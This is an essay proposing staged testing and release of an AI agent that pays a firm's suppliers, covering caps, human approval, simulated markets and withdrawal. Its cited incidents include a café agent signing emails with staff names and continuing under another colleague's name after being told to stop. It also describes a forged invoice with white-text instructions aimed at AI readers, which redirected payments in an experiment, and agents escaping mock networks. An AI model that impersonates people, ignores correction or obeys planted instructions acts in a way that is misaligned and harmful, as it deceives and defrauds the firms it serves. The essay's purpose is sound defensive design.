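Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, had this kind of problem with an agent it put in charge of a café in Stockholm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks the likely cause was the agent's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Once old orders dropped out of the window, the agent would no longer have a record of them. This failure could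 not appear in shadow mode, where the agent places no orders of its own. The mock firm could catch it if the test ran for simulated months, but the approved stage is the first with real suppliers in which it could appear.

### Approved payments

Approval keeps losses down, but it also makes the agent's failures harder to count, since nobody knows how many the approver missed. The developer can estimate this by planting 400 wrong transactions, four in each firm. If approvers catch a share *d* of the planted ones and stop *k* of the agent's own serious failures, the agent's total was probably about

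k / d.

Suppose the overseers catch 80% of the planted mistakes and stop four real ones. That implies about five real mistakes in total, so one probably got through, and the agent fails the stage. This estimate works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Zhu and Cai similarly want evaluators to measure how well and how quickly overseers detect problems and intervene, since the presence of an approval button doesn't show either.

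Having a second AI agent approve the payments would be cheaper, but Anthropic's experience with its office shop is discouraging. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of that experiment, in which the company gave its shopkeeping agent a manager, another agent based on the same model. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. People still had to approve every purchase.

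After this stage, the developer has to decide how much human review to keep. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose choosing the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then fixing it and testing it on cases that weren't used to choose it. They tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The difference depends on how well an agent's stated confidence identifies its mistakes. A target of 76% is far too low for payments, but the same method would work with a higher one. For a firm with 100 transactions a month, the same gap would mean about ten extra reviews.

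### What the caps have to limit

A cap on the agent's account doesn't limit everything the agent can commit a firm to. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still exceed its authority to buy. If it orders £3,000 of flour on 30 days' credit, the bank sees nothing until the bill arrives. In this design, the agent can therefore buy only from suppliers that take payment with the order. It pays from a separate account that holds one week's allowance, which the bookkeeper refills after checking what the agent spent.

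The weekly limit is the largest loss between two checks. If a fraud takes longer to discover and the bookkeeper keeps refilling the account, the loss will grow. In the capped stage, 13 weeks of unnoticed failures could cost £2.6 million across the 400 firms. That would require every check in every firm to fail, but the developer should at least be able to cover the £200,000 at risk in a single week.

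Some failures cost almost nothing at first. Anthropic's shopkeeper and its manager were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In the Stockholm café, the agent signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with the names of Andon Labs employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. After being told to stop, it used a different colleague's name. A spending cap would not have prevented this, so the definition of a serious failure includes deception.

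People outside the trial need protection too. At a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco, an agent hired two workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The developer of a buying agent could similarly promise to pay suppliers for any order the agent wrongly cancels.

The £50 cap keeps losses low, but it also makes the firms poor targets, so the capped stage will contain little serious fraud. Raising the cap would attract more fraud but put more of the volunteers' money at risk. It seems better to keep the cap low and pay skilled attackers to attempt the missing fraud. The developer would have to keep replacing these attackers, because testers can lose interest. Anthropic's employees gradually tired of tricking the AI shopkeeper, and the company had to bring in reporters from the Wall Street Journal.

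### A market of agents with different owners

Every stage so far tests one firm's agent at a time. After release, the agent will also deal with selling agents and compete for stock with buying agents from other developers.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions and paid, while other agents represented up to 300 businesses. The buying agents took the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, so a seller gained far more by answering quickly than by offering better terms. Customers' total gains (value minus price) also fell when the restaurant search returned 100 results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

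Newer models have replaced all of these, and the bias may have shrunk. The market was also static, since no agent learned from earlier purchases. But however good the model, the bias could never show up in a mock firm where each request gets only one reply.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a smaller market with real goods, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Agents for 69 employees, with $100 each, struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person either a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically.

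This suggests that customer satisfaction can be misleading evidence. A firm whose agent overpays by 5% on £2,000 of weekly spending loses £5,200 a year, probably without noticing, and none of the purchases counts as a serious failure. The market test therefore compares the agent's prices with independent quotes. Anthropic's participants were volunteer colleagues with little reason to cheat one another, so the gap could be larger between real businesses.

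The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, sets five requirements for a testbed of this kind. The market test would try to meet them as follows:

- *Scale.* It has 1,000 buying agents and 200 selling agents, enough for a popular supplier to run out of stock.
- *Fidelity.* The agents use the models that firms will actually use, with their normal tools and memory, for 90 simulated days. Selling agents know the true quality of their goods and buyers learn it only after paying, as in the simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026).
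- *External validity.* The developer compares simulated reply times, price changes and stock shortages with those recorded during the approved stage, and states the conditions under which people should not trust the results. This is the main reason to run the market test after that stage.
- *Safety.* The market has no connection to real suppliers, banks or email.
- *Reproducibility.* The developer saves every model version and message, and runs the market five times.

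Strong models make the simulation more realistic but limit its scale because they are expensive. At 15p per agent per simulated day, one run costs about £16,000. The foundation suggests research on using smaller models as stand-ins for the strongest ones, which could make a run several times cheaper. However, Project Deal found that a smaller model bargained differently from a larger one in the same family. The developer could use stand-ins to search for problems, then rerun any worrying cases with the strongest models.

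Other developers may not lend their agents for the test. Renting publicly available agents would solve part of the problem, but their owners could update them during a run.

### A forged invoice with hidden instructions

A fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice for £480 and adds a line, in white text on a white background, addressed to any AI system reading the file. The line states that the supplier has changed banks and that the owner has already confirmed the new details.

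This failure should first appear in the mock firm, because hired attackers can write such invoices and revise them after each attempt. Whether it does may depend on the model. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, hidden instructions often redirected all payments when the buyer was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, but had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Replay would almost certainly miss a fraudulent invoice that contains instructions for the agent. Last quarter's fraudsters mostly wrote for human bookkeepers, so the records contain few instructions aimed at software. If one transaction in 100,000 involves such an invoice, a shadow-mode run of 20,000 transactions has an 18% chance of including at least one. Shadow mode also stops the agent from emailing the supposed supplier to check, so testers wouldn't see whether it would accept the fraudster's reply.

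In the approved stage, the bookkeeper opens the invoice and sees nothing unusual, because the text is white. If the approval screen shows her the agent's summary, she may read that the owner has confirmed the change. The screen should instead show the bank's record that the firm has never paid this account. Some of the 400 planted transactions should be forged invoices like this one, to measure how often approvers still let them through.

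The capped stage blocks the payment because it exceeds £50. The attempt still counts against the agent, because a tally of completed payments alone would miss it.

After open release, a fraudster can send the invoice to all 5,000 firms. Suppose a new wording fools the agent in half of them and approvers miss 20% of the requests to pay a new account. The fraudster would get £480 from each of 500 firms, or £240,000 in total. Without the approval rule, the total would be £1.2 million. The payment provider could reduce the loss further by watching for many firms trying to add new accounts on the same morning.

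### The same wrong order in 200 firms

A wholesaler that sold till rolls singly at £1.50 each starts selling them in cases of 24 at £36, under the same product code. An agent trying to buy ten rolls orders ten cases and spends £360 instead of £15.

The mock firm's catalogue never changes unless a tester thinks of changing it, so it will probably miss this. If wholesalers make such a change about once every two years, the chance that it happens during the eight months of live testing is

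1 − e^(−0.5 × 8/12) ≈ 28%.

About 72% of the time, therefore, open release would be the first live stage in which the problem occurred. Running more transactions per month wouldn't help, because the trial needs to last longer to give suppliers more time to change things.

Even when the change falls within a trial, its effect may look small. If a fifth of firms use the wholesaler and a fifth of those reorder till rolls that day, the agent would make only four odd proposals across the 100 firms in shadow mode. Reviewers who work through disagreements one firm at a time may dismiss each as chance, so they should also group them by date and cause. In the approved stage, four bookkeepers would see a £360 bill for till rolls, and most would presumably refuse it. In the capped stage, the account would block 16 orders, enough to send the agent back.

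With 5,000 customers, the agent would place 200 of these orders in a day, costing £72,000 instead of £3,000. The wholesaler might run out, leaving other shops without till rolls. The developer can limit the damage with a brake that pauses orders for any item once they reach three times their usual daily value across all customers. In this case, it would act after 25 orders, worth £9,000. It would also delay honest orders, such as when cafés all buy ice in a heatwave, so someone has to be available to release them.

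Now that someone has thought of the pack-size change, the developer can add it to the mock firm in minutes. The market test would show the knock-on effects, such as whether agents that can't get till rolls from one wholesaler all turn to another and exhaust its stock too. But the brake matters most for changes that nobody has foreseen, and the market test's 20 staged shocks can't include those.

### Withdrawal

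Switching the agent off everywhere would stop its mistakes but leave 5,000 firms with unpaid bills. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of trustworthy robots, notes that a robot that is balancing or holding a load may likewise do harm if it simply stops, and recommends a reduced mode with explicit limits. For the buying agent, the natural choice is to return to approved payments, in which it prepares each transaction but a person has to release it.

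If approval takes a minute, each firm would need about 100 minutes a month. By then, its bookkeeper may have forgotten how the process works, or the firm may no longer employ one. The developer should therefore rehearse the change every few months, in a few firms at a time, and measure how many bills are paid late.

### How published proposals differ

Other researchers have proposed staged programmes for agents, most of them broadly similar. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends attacking the agent in tests and then running it in shadow mode with its side effects blocked. Huo and colleagues say a firm should test the whole workflow in a copy of its systems, and settle in advance which decisions need review before the agent acts, which need it afterwards and which need none.

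Some proposals give agents permissions in stages. *CAGE-1* (2026) has five levels, from an experimental agent with no access to live systems to one that carries out approved work under continuous monitoring. It advises most companies to begin with agents that can only retrieve information or prepare actions for approval. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four stages and says that progress should depend on demonstrated reliability. Neither specifies how many tasks an agent must complete when it defines its levels. This makes the levels easy to apply to many kinds of agent, but two firms could assign the same level based on very different amounts of evidence.

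*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) does include a calculation for promoting an agent. It promotes the agent one skill at a time, based on how often people correct its work over a fixed number of outputs, and also requires explicit human authorisation. Promotion by skill would suit the buying agent, which might be allowed to reorder from known suppliers long before it can choose new ones. The correction rate is a riskier measure, because it also falls when reviewers stop paying attention. The paper cites research on this kind of complacency.

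Zhu and Cai would introduce other agents, delays and changing rules in simulation before the agent uses any real system. This design runs the market test later so that it can use data from live firms. Their order is safer if the agent could do serious damage on its first day with real suppliers. Here an approver and a £500 limit reduce that risk, so waiting for the better data seems worthwhile.

This design conflicts most sharply with *The Integrator Advantage*, which offers a 90-day plan for a company's first agent and lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid. That advice is probably right for a small firm building its own agent, which at 100 transactions a month would need 25 years to accumulate the 30,000 that replay uses. A developer can pool the records of hundreds of firms and start with sums that a café could afford to lose. A firm with nobody to check the account each week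 should still follow the paper's advice.

### Cost and who runs the stages

At illustrative prices, the programme costs about £215,000, without the developer's own engineers:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 20 attackers at £3,000 each | £60,000 |
| Five runs of the market test | £81,000 |
| Payments to 100 firms in shadow mode | £50,000 |
| Computing for replay, and staff time for checking and approving | £24,000 |

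That is £43 for each of the first 5,000 customers. A developer with 200 customers would have to recover more than £1,000 from each. Several small developers could share a mock firm and a simulated market, as long as each hid its agent's failures from the others.

The live stages take eight months, and this delay may be harder to accept than the cost. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate are already giving agents corporate cards to pay vendors and buy supplies. A developer that earned nothing until the last stage could lose its market, but it could start charging after the approved stage, because an agent that prepares payments for approval is already a useful product.

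Eight months is also longer than many models stay current. When the developer switches to a new model, it can repeat the mock-firm, replay and market tests fairly quickly, then run the new model in shadow mode beside the old one.

The developer should run the mock firm and replay, because it has to fix any problems they reveal. An outside evaluator should choose the attackers and keep some of the replay records secret, so that the developer can't tune the agent to them. The payment provider should enforce the caps so that neither the agent nor the developer can change them. Each firm's owner should decide whether to take part and who approves payments.

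Only someone who sees payments from many developers' agents could spot a surge across all of them. A bank or payment network might, but it would need to know which payments come from agents. PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reports that Hong Kong is starting to test how to identify agents in payment workflows. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. Either effort could make a market-wide brake possible.

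### An agent with far greater access

The buying agent is a relatively easy case. PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026) reports US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller's view that business purchases may suit agents because explicit rules tend to govern them. The harm can also be measured in money, and an account balance can limit it. Several parts of the design would stop working if the agent instead administered the computer systems of a hospital group or a bank.

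Counting failures is the first to go. Say the agent does 10,000 tasks a year, its worst failure would cost £100 million, and its owner will accept an expected loss of £1,000 a year. The failure rate then has to be below

1,000 / (100,000,000 × 10,000) = 1 in a billion,

which would take three billion clean trials to show. No stage could supply them, so the case for release has to rest on limits that hold whatever the agent does. The owner might give it access to one system at a time, for one task, with backups that it can't reach.

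The early stages also become dangerous. An agent skilled enough to run a bank's network may be able to break out of a mock one, as agents did in 2026, so independent barriers have to be in place before the first test. In shadow mode, this agent would read passwords and patients' records, and leaking those would do more harm than leaking the one firm's invoices that the buying agent sees. Approval is also a weaker safeguard, because a person can't judge 5,000 technical commands a day the way they can judge a £360 bill for till rolls.

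A lottery among consenting firms would not be fair, because most of the people at risk would be patients or depositors who never applied to take part. A public authority would have to decide whether such a trial should happen at all. For some kinds of access, the programme might never let the agent go beyond approved actions, and might reserve a few irreversible actions for people.
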